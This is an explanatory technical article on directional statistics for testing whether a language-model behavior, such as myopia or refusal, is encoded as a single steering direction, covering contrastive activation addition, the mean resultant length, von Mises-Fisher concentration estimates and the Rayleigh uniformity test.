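# Statistical tests for whether a model behavior is encoded as a single direction

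## What does it mean for a behavior to be encoded as a single direction?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector of numbers for each token position, called the activation, which the next layer updates. Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model from Meta used in much of the steering research, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Steering adds the same vector to the activations at a chosen layer, whatever the input, to try to make the output show more or less of some behavior, such as refusing requests.

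This makes sense only if the behavior corresponds, at least roughly, to one direction in that 4,096-dimensional space. If a model encoded refusals to help with weapons and refusals to give medical advice along unrelated directions, a single refusal vector would be a mixture of the two. Statisticians have long had tools for analyzing directions, such as wind bearings, that could in principle check this assumption. But researchers use "encoded as a direction" for several different claims, and it is easy to mistake a test of one for a test of another.

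### From a pair of prompts to a steering vector

The usual recipe is Contrastive Activation Addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced. It starts from contrast pairs: two inputs that are alike except that one shows the behavior and the other does not. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, works through a pair for myopia, the preference for a small reward now over a large one later. The question offers 100 dollars after a week as option A, or 10 dollars right now as option B. The positive member of the pair is the question with "B" already filled in as the answer. The negative member is the same question with "A" filled in. The model processes both, and the researcher records the activation at the answer letter (Braun does this at layer 13) and subtracts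 one from the other. The result is a difference vector, and the steering vector is the mean of the difference vectors:

$$d_i = a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-), \qquad s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th question, $y_i^+$ is the answer that matches the behavior, $y_i^-$ is the answer that does not, $a$ is the activation at the chosen layer, and $n$ is the number of pairs, 250 in Braun's experiments. Steering replaces each activation $a$ with $a + \lambda s$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ sets the strength and a negative value reverses the direction.

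Panickssery and colleagues vary only the answer letter so that everything else about the question cancels in the subtraction, but the difference still includes the effect of the letter itself. They observed that activations in this format always separate by whether the token is "A" or "B", whatever the behavior. If the myopic answer is B in half of the questions and A in the other half, the letter's contribution averages out of $s$ but remains in every individual difference vector, with one sign in half of them and the opposite sign in the rest.

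The pairing also matters, because any statistic on the individual difference vectors depends partly on the choice of pairs. The mean of the differences equals the difference of the two means, so shuffling which negative activation goes with which positive one leaves the steering vector unchanged. But shuffling would change the individual difference vectors and the angles between them, as Braun points out.

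### Why the difference vectors get scaled to unit length

Length doesn't matter if the question is about direction, so we can divide each difference vector by its length to get a unit vector $u_i = d_i / \lVert d_i \rVert$. These unit vectors lie on the surface of a sphere, where the statistics of directions apply. Cosine similarity, the measure most steering studies report, also ignores length (it is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions).

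Scaling the difference vectors to unit length keeps a few long ones from dominating the average. For example, if two difference vectors are at right angles, with lengths 9 and 1, their plain average points about 6 degrees away from the longer one, while the average of their unit versions points 45 degrees away from both. The mean direction on the sphere is therefore not strictly the direction of the steering vector, and the gap grows when the vectors' lengths are related to their directions.

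The lengths of the difference vectors also carry information. Braun measured them for 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behavior, with 500 pairs per dataset. The behaviors that responded better to steering had longer vectors, and their lengths varied more. After Braun divided the lengths by each dataset's average, the distributions looked much alike. This suggests that scaling the vectors mostly removes one number per behavior, the typical size of the change in activation. That number doesn't help determine whether the vectors agree, but it is useful for choosing $\lambda$.

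*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows how easily the two uses are confused. Its example is a well-known study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, which added a mean-difference vector to activations at its full length and, separately, normalized the same vector and removed the activations' component along it. The vector's length affects the first operation, but the second depends only on the line through the origin along which the vector lies, so reversing its sign changes nothing. Both interventions worked, and the study reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. A unit vector is a third kind of object, since it keeps the sign but not the length.

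### The weak and the strong hypothesis

Steering is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts, or "features", as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularizing the phrase. The survey counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

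Lewis Smith's *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) points out that the usual wording combines two hypotheses. In the weak form, "some or many" of the features a network uses are directions, while in the strong form, "all (or the vast majority of)" them are. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. Braun calls the strong form almost certainly false for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

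Neither form helps much with a particular behavior. The strong form would justify steering for almost any behavior, but the evidence goes against it. The weak form can be true even if a given behavior is not encoded as a single direction. Lee and colleagues complain that no counterexample can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the failed feature was not one of the "some". Somebody who wants to steer a model away from myopia therefore has to test whether myopia itself is encoded as a single direction.

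### Four claims that often run together

Even for one behavior, "it is a single direction" can mean at least four things.

| Claim | More exactly | Data that can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The difference vectors share a mean direction | Over all pairs of this kind, the average of the $u_i$ is not zero | Difference vectors |
| They vary only by noise around it | The $u_i$ form one cluster about that mean, with no further structure | Difference vectors |
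| An observer can read the behavior off along it | For a single activation $a$, the score $s \cdot a$ indicates whether the behavior is present | Individual activations with labels |
| Moving along it changes the behavior | Replacing $a$ with $a + \lambda s$ shifts what the model outputs | Outputs with and without steering |

Earlier work drew parts of this division. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) gave two formal versions of the hypothesis and proved that one connects to reading a concept with a linear probe (a classifier that scores activations along one direction) and the other to steering. In their survey, Lee and colleagues find three versions in that paper: a shared subspace for all pairs, measurement, and intervention. Park and colleagues unify them by choosing a suitable inner product, but Lee and colleagues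 note that the proof covers only the model's last layer, while steering usually happens in the middle layers.

In general, one of these claims can be true while another is false. With the answer letters, the difference vectors can share a mean direction without scattering around it as noise. Suppose, as a toy example, that the behavior and the letter contribute equally to each difference vector, at right angles to each other, and that the letter's sign is positive in half of the pairs. Each difference vector then falls in one of two tight clusters, which are at right angles to each other and 45 degrees from the mean direction. The average of the unit vectors still has length 0.71, which looks like strong agreement.

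Even when the difference vectors all agree, a probe along their shared direction may be nearly useless for detecting the behavior from a single activation, because a difference vector records only the change within a pair and not the starting point. Suppose the two members of every pair differ by exactly 1 unit along the same direction, while the questions themselves vary along that direction with a standard deviation of 10. Within a pair, the positive activation would always score higher. But if the positive and negative activations came from different questions, the positive one would score higher only about 53 percent of the time (assuming a normal distribution), compared with 50 percent by chance.

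The best direction for reading a concept from a model's activations (probing) can also differ from the best direction for changing the model's behavior (steering). In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. For each concept, they built a continuous range of directions from the mean difference to a discriminant, which corrects the mean difference for how widely activations vary within each class. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction could do better just because it was applied more strongly. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

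A two-dimensional case shows why this can happen. Let the two class means differ by 1 along each axis, and let the activations within each class have variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The best linear reader gives almost no weight to the noisy first axis, so it points about 44 degrees away from the mean difference. It separates the classes about five times as well as the mean difference direction does, measured in standard deviations. But the classes differ along both axes, so a push along the reader's direction would supply only half of that difference. A behavior that reads poorly along $s$ may therefore still read well along another direction.

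Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) formalize the distinction in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. A model represents features linearly if each activation is a sum of fixed representation vectors, one per feature, weighted by how strongly that feature is present. The features are also linearly accessible if, for each one, the inner product of the activation with some probe vector recovers that weight. If at most $k$ out of $m$ features are present at once, on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough for an arbitrary decoder, but linear probes need at least order $(k^2/\log k)\,\log(m/k)$. A layer can therefore represent every feature as a direction and still have too few dimensions for linear probes to recover them all. The proof also allows the representation vectors of different features to be strongly correlated, provided each is nearly orthogonal to the other features'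 probe vectors.

Changing a behavior with a steering vector also doesn't show that the vector matches a concept inside the model. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared steering vectors for 950 concepts with the features that sparse autoencoders find in Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into a large dictionary of directions, many of which people can interpret. The vectors with the largest effects on behavior were nearly orthogonal to the dictionary's features for the same concepts. The dictionary is itself a learned approximation, which might explain part of the mismatch, but the result still casts doubt on inferring representation from steering alone.

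The geometry of difference vectors can address the first two claims in the table. It bears on the third only within pairs. If a difference vector makes an acute angle with $s$, the positive member of that pair scores higher than the negative one. The geometry can't test the fourth claim, because the effect of a push depends on all the later layers, and difference vectors come from runs without a push. Studies sometimes draw broader conclusions from this geometry. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) write that high agreement among difference vectors suggests a coherent linear representation of the behavior. The cosines alone would not support that conclusion, but they also measured separability and steering directly.

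### What a testable claim has to name

Lee and colleagues argue that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question, because the answer changes with the model, the layer or location, the feature and the data distribution. Their best example of the feature making a difference is a small model trained on records of Othello board games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 percent. The choice of data can matter as much, as with a set of word embeddings (fixed vectors for words) that scored 75 percent on one test of analogies and below 30 percent on a larger one.

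The survey therefore proposes that a claim fix all four and then state which of two things it asserts. One is that the representation forms: there are a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell_f\big(W a(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $y_f(x)$ is the true value of the feature for input $x$, $\ell_f$ is a measure of error and $\varepsilon$ is the error one is willing to tolerate. The other is that the model uses the representation: a specified intervention on it produces the corresponding change in output. Probes provide evidence of formation, and only interventions provide evidence of use.

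In the myopia example, the model is Llama 2 7B Chat, the location is layer 13 at the answer letter, the feature is choosing the smaller, sooner reward, and the data are multiple-choice questions that offer this choice. A positive result would not show whether the same direction appears at layer 20, or when the model gives financial advice in ordinary prose. For tests on difference vectors, the pairing must also be specified.

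The formation condition allows more than one direction, because $W$ can have several rows. A feature that takes two dimensions to describe, such as a position on a circle, could therefore satisfy it. Yao and colleagues also stress that a linear representation need not be one-dimensional. So a behavior can count as "linearly represented" under the survey's definition and still be a poor candidate for steering with one vector.

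### Two objections to testing the hypothesis statistically

A statistical test needs a null hypothesis, a description of what the data would look like if the effect were absent. In their survey, Lee and colleagues object that specifying one for linear representation takes strong assumptions, since nobody knows how activations would be arranged in a model without linear representations. They also object that rejecting the null does not establish linearity. For example, rejecting the hypothesis that activations follow a multivariate normal distribution shows only that they do not follow that kind of distribution. Finally, they question the statistical models that such work assumes for the data, and say that the von Mises-Fisher distribution, the standard bell-shaped distribution on a sphere, is hard to justify.

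These complaints are fair, and the answer letters show how the second could arise. Suppose a dataset put the myopic option under B in every question. All the difference vectors would then share a component for "B rather than A", and with enough pairs, a test would decisively reject the null hypothesis that the vectors are spread evenly over the sphere. The vectors would really share a direction, but it might have nothing to do with myopia.

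Lee and colleagues grant that the statistical approach gives concrete, well-scoped results when its assumptions are explicit, and they note that few studies have tried it. The objections apply most to inferring from a rejected null hypothesis that the model represents the behavior linearly. They apply less to the narrower claims that the difference vectors share a mean direction and scatter around it as noise would, because those claims are about how a set of unit vectors is distributed. Testing them still requires a sensible null hypothesis, and it may not be sensible to assume that the vectors spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions.

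## How tightly do the difference vectors gather around one direction?

The simplest measure of agreement among difference vectors is the length of their average, after scaling each of them to unit length. Statisticians call it the mean resultant length and write it as $\bar R$:

$$\bar R = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \Big\rVert$$

The length of the unit vectors' average, $\bar R$, is 1 if the vectors are identical and 0 if they cancel. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (Kulkarni, 2026) gives the example of 24 hourly wind readings from JFK Airport in New York. Their average direction is 6.3 degrees, just east of north, and $\bar R$ is 0.94, so the wind came from roughly the same direction for most of the day.

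### R̄ as an average cosine

$\bar R$ is also an average cosine similarity. Let $m$ be the mean direction, which is the sum of the unit vectors divided by its own length. The cosine between $u_i$ and $m$ is their inner product, and the average of these cosines is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i \cdot m \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\big(\sum_i u_i\big)\cdot\big(\sum_j u_j\big)}{\lVert \sum_j u_j \rVert} \;=\; \frac{\lVert \sum_i u_i \rVert}{n} \;=\; \bar R$$

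When $\bar R = 0.5$, a typical difference vector lies about 60 degrees from the mean direction. A steering study that averages the cosines between the difference vectors and the steering vector is computing nearly the same number as $\bar R$. The two differ only because the steering vector is a plain mean, which gives longer difference vectors more weight.

The vectors can have structure even when $\bar R$ is low. Kulkarni points out that two tight clusters pointing in opposite directions can give a value near 0. Multiple-choice contrast pairs could easily produce this pattern if the answer letter contributed far more to each difference vector than the behavior did.

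*Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* (Yusupov, Maksimov and colleagues, 2025) studied whether the activations at different tokens become more alike from layer to layer in three language models. One of its measures was $\bar R$, chosen because it treats opposite vectors as disagreeing. Measures based on singular values would count a vector and its negative as alike, because both lie on the same line. The paper's example is a text consisting of the words "good" and "bad", whose activations might point in opposite directions.

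Braun also compares the average length of the original difference vectors with the length of their mean. The ratio of the first to the second is close to 1 when the vectors agree and grows when they disagree, because their components cancel in the mean. If all the difference vectors had the same length, the ratio would be exactly $1/\bar R$, or 2 when $\bar R = 0.5$. A behavior with poor agreement therefore tends to have a short steering vector, so the same multiplier $\lambda$ steers the model more weakly.

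### Why the average pairwise cosine is safer

Instead of comparing each vector with the mean direction, we can compare the vectors with one another. Let $\bar c$ be the average cosine over all pairs of different vectors. The squared length of the sum contains $n$ products of a vector with itself, each equal to 1, and $n(n-1)$ products of two different vectors:

$$n^2\bar R^2 = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} u_i\cdot u_j = n + n(n-1)\,\bar c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\bar R^2 = 1 + (n-1)\,\bar c$$

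Either measure can therefore be computed from the other once $n$ is known, but they are on different scales. For large $n$, $\bar c$ is roughly the square of $\bar R$. In the earlier example with two clusters at right angles, $\bar R$ was 0.71 and $\bar c$ is 0.50. Comparing "average cosine" across steering papers requires knowing which measure each paper used.

$\bar c$ has the advantage of not depending systematically on the number of contrast pairs. $\bar R$ does, because each vector is part of the mean it is compared with. If 250 vectors are drawn uniformly at random from a sphere in 4,096 dimensions, any two are almost perpendicular, but each has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{250} = 0.063$ with the mean direction because it contributed to the mean. The average of $\bar c$ over repeated samples is exactly 0.

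In general, let $\rho$ be the value that $\bar R$ would approach with unlimited data. For two independent vectors, the expected cosine is the inner product of their expected values, which is $\rho^2$. Jabbar, Jiang and Popov (2026), in *Unbiased estimation of squared concentration in the Fisher-von Mises-Langevin distribution*, accordingly give $\bar c = (n\bar R^2-1)/(n-1)$ as an unbiased estimate of $\rho^2$. The expected value of $\bar R^2$ is larger, at $\rho^2 + (1-\rho^2)/n$. The size of the error depends on how many pairs there are:

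| True value ρ | Typical R̄, 6 pairs | Typical R̄, 20 pairs | Typical R̄, 250 pairs | Average c̄, any number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

An $\bar R$ of 0.45 would be strong agreement among 250 pairs, but with only six pairs it is barely distinguishable from what unrelated directions would produce.

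The argument for $\bar c$ assumes that the contrast pairs are independent draws, but not that they come from any particular distribution. If a researcher wrote 250 questions by making small changes to ten templates, the vectors from one template would resemble one another, and $\bar c$ would be too high an estimate for questions in general. The square root of $\bar c$ is also a slightly biased estimate of $\rho$, and $\bar c$ itself can be slightly negative.

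### The von Mises-Fisher distribution

$\bar R$ and $\bar c$ describe a sample. To go further, for example to compare one cluster with several, we need a model of how the vectors scatter. The standard choice is the von Mises-Fisher distribution, which gives a unit vector $u$ in $p$ dimensions the density

$$f(u \mid \mu, \kappa) = C_p(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\, \mu\cdot u}, \qquad \frac{1}{C_p(\kappa)} = (2\pi)^{p/2}\, \kappa^{1-p/2}\, I_{p/2-1}(\kappa)$$

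Here $\mu$ is the mean direction, $\kappa$ is the concentration, and $I_\nu$ is the modified Bessel function of the first kind. The factor $C_p$ makes the total probability 1. The vectors are evenly spread when $\kappa = 0$ and gather around $\mu$ as $\kappa$ grows.

The density depends only on the angle between $u$ and $\mu$, so the model assumes equal scatter in every direction perpendicular to $\mu$. That is a strong assumption for language models, whose activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The usual defense is that the model assumes as little as possible beyond the mean vector. Banerjee, Dhillon and colleagues (2005) note in *Clustering on the Unit Hypersphere using von Mises-Fisher Distributions* that it has the highest entropy of all distributions on the sphere with a given mean vector. This makes it a reasonable default, but it isn't evidence that difference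 vectors follow it.

To fit the model by maximum likelihood, we choose the $\mu$ and $\kappa$ under which the observed vectors are most probable. The log-likelihood is

$$n \log C_p(\kappa) + \kappa\, \mu \cdot \sum_i u_i$$

For any positive $\kappa$, the second term is largest when $\mu$ points along the sum of the vectors, so the estimate of $\mu$ is the mean direction $m$ from above. Setting the derivative with respect to $\kappa$ to zero then gives

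$$A_p(\hat\kappa) = \frac{I_{p/2}(\hat\kappa)}{I_{p/2-1}(\hat\kappa)} = \bar R$$

The ratio $A_p$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $\kappa$ goes from 0 to infinity, so every $\bar R$ below 1 corresponds to exactly one $\hat\kappa$.

The fit uses only $m$ and $\bar R$ from the data, so it can't show that the model is wrong. In the toy example, the $\bar R$ of 0.71 gives a $\hat\kappa$ of about 5,790 in 4,096 dimensions. Under a von Mises-Fisher distribution with that concentration, nearly all the pairwise cosines would fall between 0.47 and 0.53, but in the toy data they are all close to either 0 or 1. Detecting the two clusters requires comparing the fit with a mixture model, or at least looking at the individual cosines.

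### Getting from R̄ to κ

No simple formula inverts $A_p$, and the Bessel functions in it are awkward to evaluate directly in high dimensions. With $p = 4{,}096$ and $\kappa = 260$, both are around $10^{-1560}$, far below the smallest number that double-precision arithmetic can represent.

Banerjee and colleagues avoided the problem with a continued fraction:

$$A_p(\kappa) = \cfrac{1}{\dfrac{p}{\kappa} + \cfrac{1}{\dfrac{p+2}{\kappa} + \cdots}}$$

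The part of the denominator after $p/\kappa$ has nearly the same form as the whole fraction, so they replaced it with $\bar R$. That gives $1/\bar R \approx p/\kappa + \bar R$, or $\kappa \approx p\bar R/(1-\bar R^2)$. They then found by experiment that subtracting $\bar R^3/(1-\bar R^2)$ made the result more accurate:

$$\hat\kappa \approx \frac{\bar R\,(p - \bar R^2)}{1 - \bar R^2}$$

In their check at 1,000 dimensions with a true value of 800, this formula gave 800.13. An older textbook approximation meant for $\bar R$ close to 0 gave 777, and another meant for $\bar R$ close to 1 gave 1,121.

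Hornik and Grün (2013, *On maximum likelihood estimation of the concentration parameter of von Mises–Fisher distributions*) later proved that the formula's error is never more than $1.5\bar R$, and that this limit falls to about $0.5\bar R$ in high dimensions. For $\bar R = 0.5$ and $p = 4{,}096$, the formula is therefore within about 0.25 of the exact solution, which is near 2,730.

Several refinements exist. Tanabe and colleagues showed in 2007 that the solution always lies between $(p-2)\bar R/(1-\bar R^2)$ and $p\bar R/(1-\bar R^2)$, and proposed an iteration that converges to it. Baricz (2013), in *Remarks on a parameter estimation for von Mises-Fisher distributions*, found an error in their proof and repaired it, so the method stands. Sra (2012), in *A short note on parameter approximation for von Mises-Fisher distributions*, followed up on the same work. The recommendation from that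 note, as Sra (2016), in *Directional Statistics in Machine Learning*, restates it, is to start from the simple formula and take two steps of Newton's method:

$$\kappa_{\text{new}} = \kappa - \frac{A_p(\kappa) - \bar R}{1 - A_p(\kappa)^2 - \frac{p-1}{\kappa}A_p(\kappa)}$$

For difference vectors, these refinements hardly matter. The error from having only 250 contrast pairs is far larger than the error in the formula.

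### What a concentration of 260 means

Suppose we have 250 difference vectors in 4,096 dimensions and they are in fact evenly spread. $\bar R$ will be close to 0.063, and the formula gives

$$\hat\kappa \approx \frac{0.0632 \times (4096 - 0.004)}{1 - 0.004} \approx 260$$

The true concentration is 0. If instead $\bar R = 0.5$, the formula gives $0.5 \times 4095.75 / 0.75 \approx 2{,}730$.

In three dimensions, a concentration of $\kappa = 260$ would be very tight, with half of the vectors within about 4 degrees of the mean direction and 95 percent within about 9 degrees. In 4,096 dimensions, with the same concentration, the typical vector lies about 86 degrees from the mean direction.

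The density formula is the same in both cases, and the density at the mean direction $\mu$ is $e^{260}$, or roughly $10^{113}$, times as high as at a right angle to it. But hardly any vectors land near $\mu$, because that region has so little area. In 4,096 dimensions, nearly all of the sphere's surface lies close to a right angle from any given direction.

Another way to see the effect of dimension uses a result that *movMF*, an article on a software package for fitting these distributions, credits to a textbook by Mardia and Jupp. If a normal distribution is centered on $\mu$ with variance $1/\kappa$ in every coordinate, the draws that have length 1 follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution with concentration $\kappa$. Each added dimension adds a coordinate of noise with the same variance, so a larger $\kappa$ is needed to keep the vectors equally close to $\mu$.

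| Dimensions | κ when R̄ = 0.5 | R̄ when κ = 260 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.996 |
| 100 | 66.5 | 0.83 |
| 4,096 | 2,730 | 0.063 |
| 8,192 | 5,461 | 0.032 |

Comparing $\kappa$ across models of different width is misleading because $\kappa$ also depends on the width. Llama 2 70B has activations of 8,192 numbers, twice as many as the 7B model. If the difference vectors for some behavior had $\bar R = 0.5$ in both, $\kappa$ would be twice as large in the 70B model even though the angles were the same. If $\kappa$ were 2,730 in both, $\bar R$ would be 0.5 in the smaller model and only 0.30 in the larger one. Dividing $\kappa$ by $p$ removes most of the problem, but the result is close to $\bar R/(1-\bar R^2)$, so one might as well report $\bar R$, or better $\bar c$, along with the number of pairs.

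Within a single model, ranking sets of vectors by $\kappa$ gives the same order as ranking them by $\bar R$. In *Directional Concentration Uncertainty*, Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) used $1/\kappa$ to measure a language model's uncertainty. They sampled ten answers to each question, embedded each answer with a separate model, and fitted $\kappa$ to the resulting vectors. They then tested how well the measure separated correct from incorrect answers, using a score that depends only on ranking. Since every question had ten answers and the same embedding model, $1-\bar R$ would have received exactly the same score. The method may well work, but its success doesn't show that the von Mises-Fisher distribution fits.

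### The bias in κ

The maximum-likelihood estimate of $\kappa$ is too high on average, and the $\hat\kappa$ of 260 for evenly spread vectors is an extreme case. Jabbar and colleagues review earlier results showing this bias and prove that no estimator is unbiased for every value of $\kappa$, whatever the dimension or sample size.

The proof uses the fact that the average value of any estimator is a smooth function of the vector $\kappa\mu$. If an estimator of $\kappa$ is unbiased, that average must equal the vector's length. But as the vector moves along a straight line through the origin, its length falls to 0 and rises again, tracing a V with a sharp corner. A smooth function can't have such a corner, so no unbiased estimator of $\kappa$ exists. The same obstacle doesn't arise for $\kappa^2$, because the squared length traces a parabola, which is smooth.

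Jabbar and colleagues therefore propose estimating $\kappa^2$. They write it as a series in even powers of $\rho$ and estimate each power from products of cosines between different vectors, much as $\bar c$ estimates $\rho^2$. In simulations with 20 vectors on a circle and a true $\kappa$ of 1, the square of the maximum-likelihood estimate was about 40 percent too high on average, while their estimate was within 1 percent. Their simulations went up to 100 dimensions. In 100 dimensions, $\kappa = 1$ is almost an even spread, and every method did poorly there.

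In one of their examples, which used 20 clusters of word embeddings in 100 dimensions, their estimates of $\kappa^2$ were too low. The maximum-likelihood values were 3 to 24 percent higher, which they took as a sign that the maximum-likelihood estimate was wrong. But even the smallest cluster had 446 words, enough to keep that estimate's usual bias below 1 percent. They had cut their series off after three terms, and evaluating the missing terms at the fitted concentrations accounts for nearly the whole gap.

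For most work on difference vectors, replacing $\bar R$ with $\sqrt{\bar c}$ in the formula for $\kappa$, or with 0 if $\bar c$ is negative, corrects the bias well enough. In the worked example with $\bar R = 0.5$, this lowers $\hat\kappa$ by 1 percent, from 2,730 to about 2,703. For the evenly spread vectors, it lowers the estimate from 260 to between 0 and about 50 in most samples. The bias therefore matters most when agreement is weak, which is also when a researcher would most want a formal test of $\kappa = 0$ to determine whether there is any agreement at all.

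### SAND, a steering vector from the same model

The statistics described so far come from outside steering research, and their developers tried them on simulated vectors, documents, gene-expression data and taxi trips. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) applies the von Mises-Fisher distribution to difference vectors from language models. Nguyen and Leng were interested in the direction $\mu$ and did not need to estimate $\kappa$.

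They assume that each concept is a unit vector, and that the difference vectors, once scaled to unit length, are draws from a von Mises-Fisher distribution around it. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the concept is then the direction of the summed unit vectors. They call the method SAND, for Sum of Activation-based Normalized Differences. It differs from the plain mean only in how much weight each difference vector gets:

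$$\text{plain mean: } \sum_i d_i \qquad\qquad \text{SAND: } \sum_i \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

SAND gives all difference vectors equal weight, whatever their length. A second version divides each vector by a length that accounts for how the model's token embeddings vary, based on the inner product of Park and colleagues. This changes only the weight each difference vector gets in the sum.

The choice of weights made little difference in Nguyen and Leng's experiments. They computed directions for truthfulness from six question-and-answer examples, and directions for utility from 20 to 1,000 pairs of scenarios in which one scenario was better for the person involved. Both versions of SAND gave directions close to the plain mean, especially from the middle layers onward. All three were much less similar to the direction from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line along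 which the data vary most.

One proposed explanation for why SAND matches the plain mean is that activations tend to occupy a narrow cone. A simpler explanation may be enough. If the length of a difference vector is unrelated to its direction, the plain mean and the sum of unit vectors point the same way on average, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Nguyen and Leng then replaced PCA with SAND in an existing method for reading concepts from activations, and tested it on Llama 2 models of three sizes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, average accuracy rose from 60.7 to 62.3 percent. On four other question-answering benchmarks with results for all three sizes, average gains ranged from 0.3 to 5 percentage points.

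They also steered the 7B model at its last layer with directions for "male to female", "lowercase to uppercase" and "French to Spanish", and measured the probabilities of "queen" and "King" relative to "king". SAND's directions moved the probabilities as intended, but PCA's directions for the first two changes moved them the opposite way. The comparison may be unfair to PCA, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and flipping it might have fixed both cases.

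The accuracy tables don't include the plain mean of the difference vectors, which is the natural baseline to compare against. Its direction was very close to SAND's, so the gains over PCA probably come more from averaging the difference vectors than from the von Mises-Fisher model.

Nguyen and Leng did not test the model's assumption that the difference vectors form one cluster, so their results don't support it either. The formula returns a direction for any set of vectors whose sum isn't zero. Given the toy data with two clusters, SAND would still return a single direction, halfway between them.

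## What does it show that the directions are not spread evenly?

A uniformity test checks whether a set of unit vectors could plausibly have come from a distribution on the sphere in which every direction is equally likely. In the von Mises-Fisher model, that null hypothesis is $\kappa = 0$. With 250 difference vectors in 4,096 dimensions, rejecting it is little help to anyone who wants to steer a model, because the most common test can reject when the vectors agree far too weakly to give a precise estimate of a direction.

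### The Rayleigh test

The classical test, which Lord Rayleigh published in 1919, rejects uniformity when $\bar R$ is too large. Its statistic is $np\bar R^2$ for $n$ vectors in $p$ dimensions.

If the vectors are evenly spread, each coordinate has mean 0 and variance $1/p$, because the $p$ squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1. Averaging $n$ independent vectors divides the variance by $n$. Multiplying the average by $\sqrt{np}$ therefore gives $p$ coordinates with variance 1, and the sum of their squares is the statistic $np\bar R^2$. When $p$ is fixed and $n$ is large, the central limit theorem makes these coordinates behave like independent standard normal variables, so the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $p$ and variance $2p$. The test rejects even spread at the 5 percent level when the statistic exceeds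 the 95th percentile of that distribution. If the vectors are in fact evenly spread, this happens about 5 percent of the time.

Steering data have the opposite shape, with few vectors and many dimensions, so this argument doesn't cover them. Paindaveine and Verdebout (2016), in *On high-dimensional sign tests*, closed the gap. They proved that when $n$ and $p$ both grow, at whatever relative speed, the statistic minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation, approaches a standard normal distribution. Since $n\bar R^2 = 1 + (n-1)\bar c$, the standardized statistic has a simple form in terms of the average pairwise cosine $\bar c$:

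$$\frac{np\bar R^2 - p}{\sqrt{2p}} = \sqrt{\frac{p}{2}}\,(n-1)\,\bar c$$

Paindaveine and Verdebout still recommend the chi-squared cutoff because the normal one rejected slightly too often in their simulations. The choice makes almost no difference in our example, where the cutoffs for $np\bar R^2$ are about 4,246 and 4,245. *Frame theory in directional statistics* (2011) gives a corrected statistic that follows the chi-squared distribution more closely in fixed dimensions, with an error of order $1/n^2$ instead of $1/n$, but here the correction changes the value at the cutoff by only about 0.3.

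### Rejection at an average cosine of 0.00015

With 250 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the factor in front of $\bar c$ is $45.25 \times 249 \approx 11{,}268$. The test rejects when the standardized statistic exceeds 1.645, so the cutoff for the average pairwise cosine is $1.645/11{,}268 \approx 0.00015$. This is equivalent to rejecting when $\bar R$ exceeds 0.0644, compared with the 0.0632 that an even spread would give.

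The cosine between two random vectors in this space typically differs from 0 by about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.0156$, a hundred times the cutoff. But 250 vectors form 31,125 pairs, and if the vectors are spread evenly, the cosines of different pairs are uncorrelated, so their average has a standard deviation of only $0.0156/\sqrt{31{,}125} \approx 0.00009$.

The table shows what different levels of agreement would mean for someone building a steering vector. As before, $\rho$ is the value that $\bar R$ would approach with unlimited data. The last column gives the typical angle between the mean direction of the 250 vectors and the true direction, if the vectors scatter equally on all sides of it.

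| Average pairwise cosine | ρ | Standardized Rayleigh statistic | Error in the estimated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00015 | 0.012 | 1.7 | 79° |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 11 | 63° |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 113 | 32° |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 2,817 | 6° |

When the statistic is right at the cutoff, the direction computed from the sample is nearly perpendicular to the true shared direction, because about 96 percent of the average's squared length is noise. Even with a statistic of 11, which would count as overwhelming evidence in most sciences, the estimate is 63 degrees off. Rejecting an even spread is therefore very weak evidence for a single usable direction. It also doesn't show that the direction encodes the behavior rather than the answer letter.

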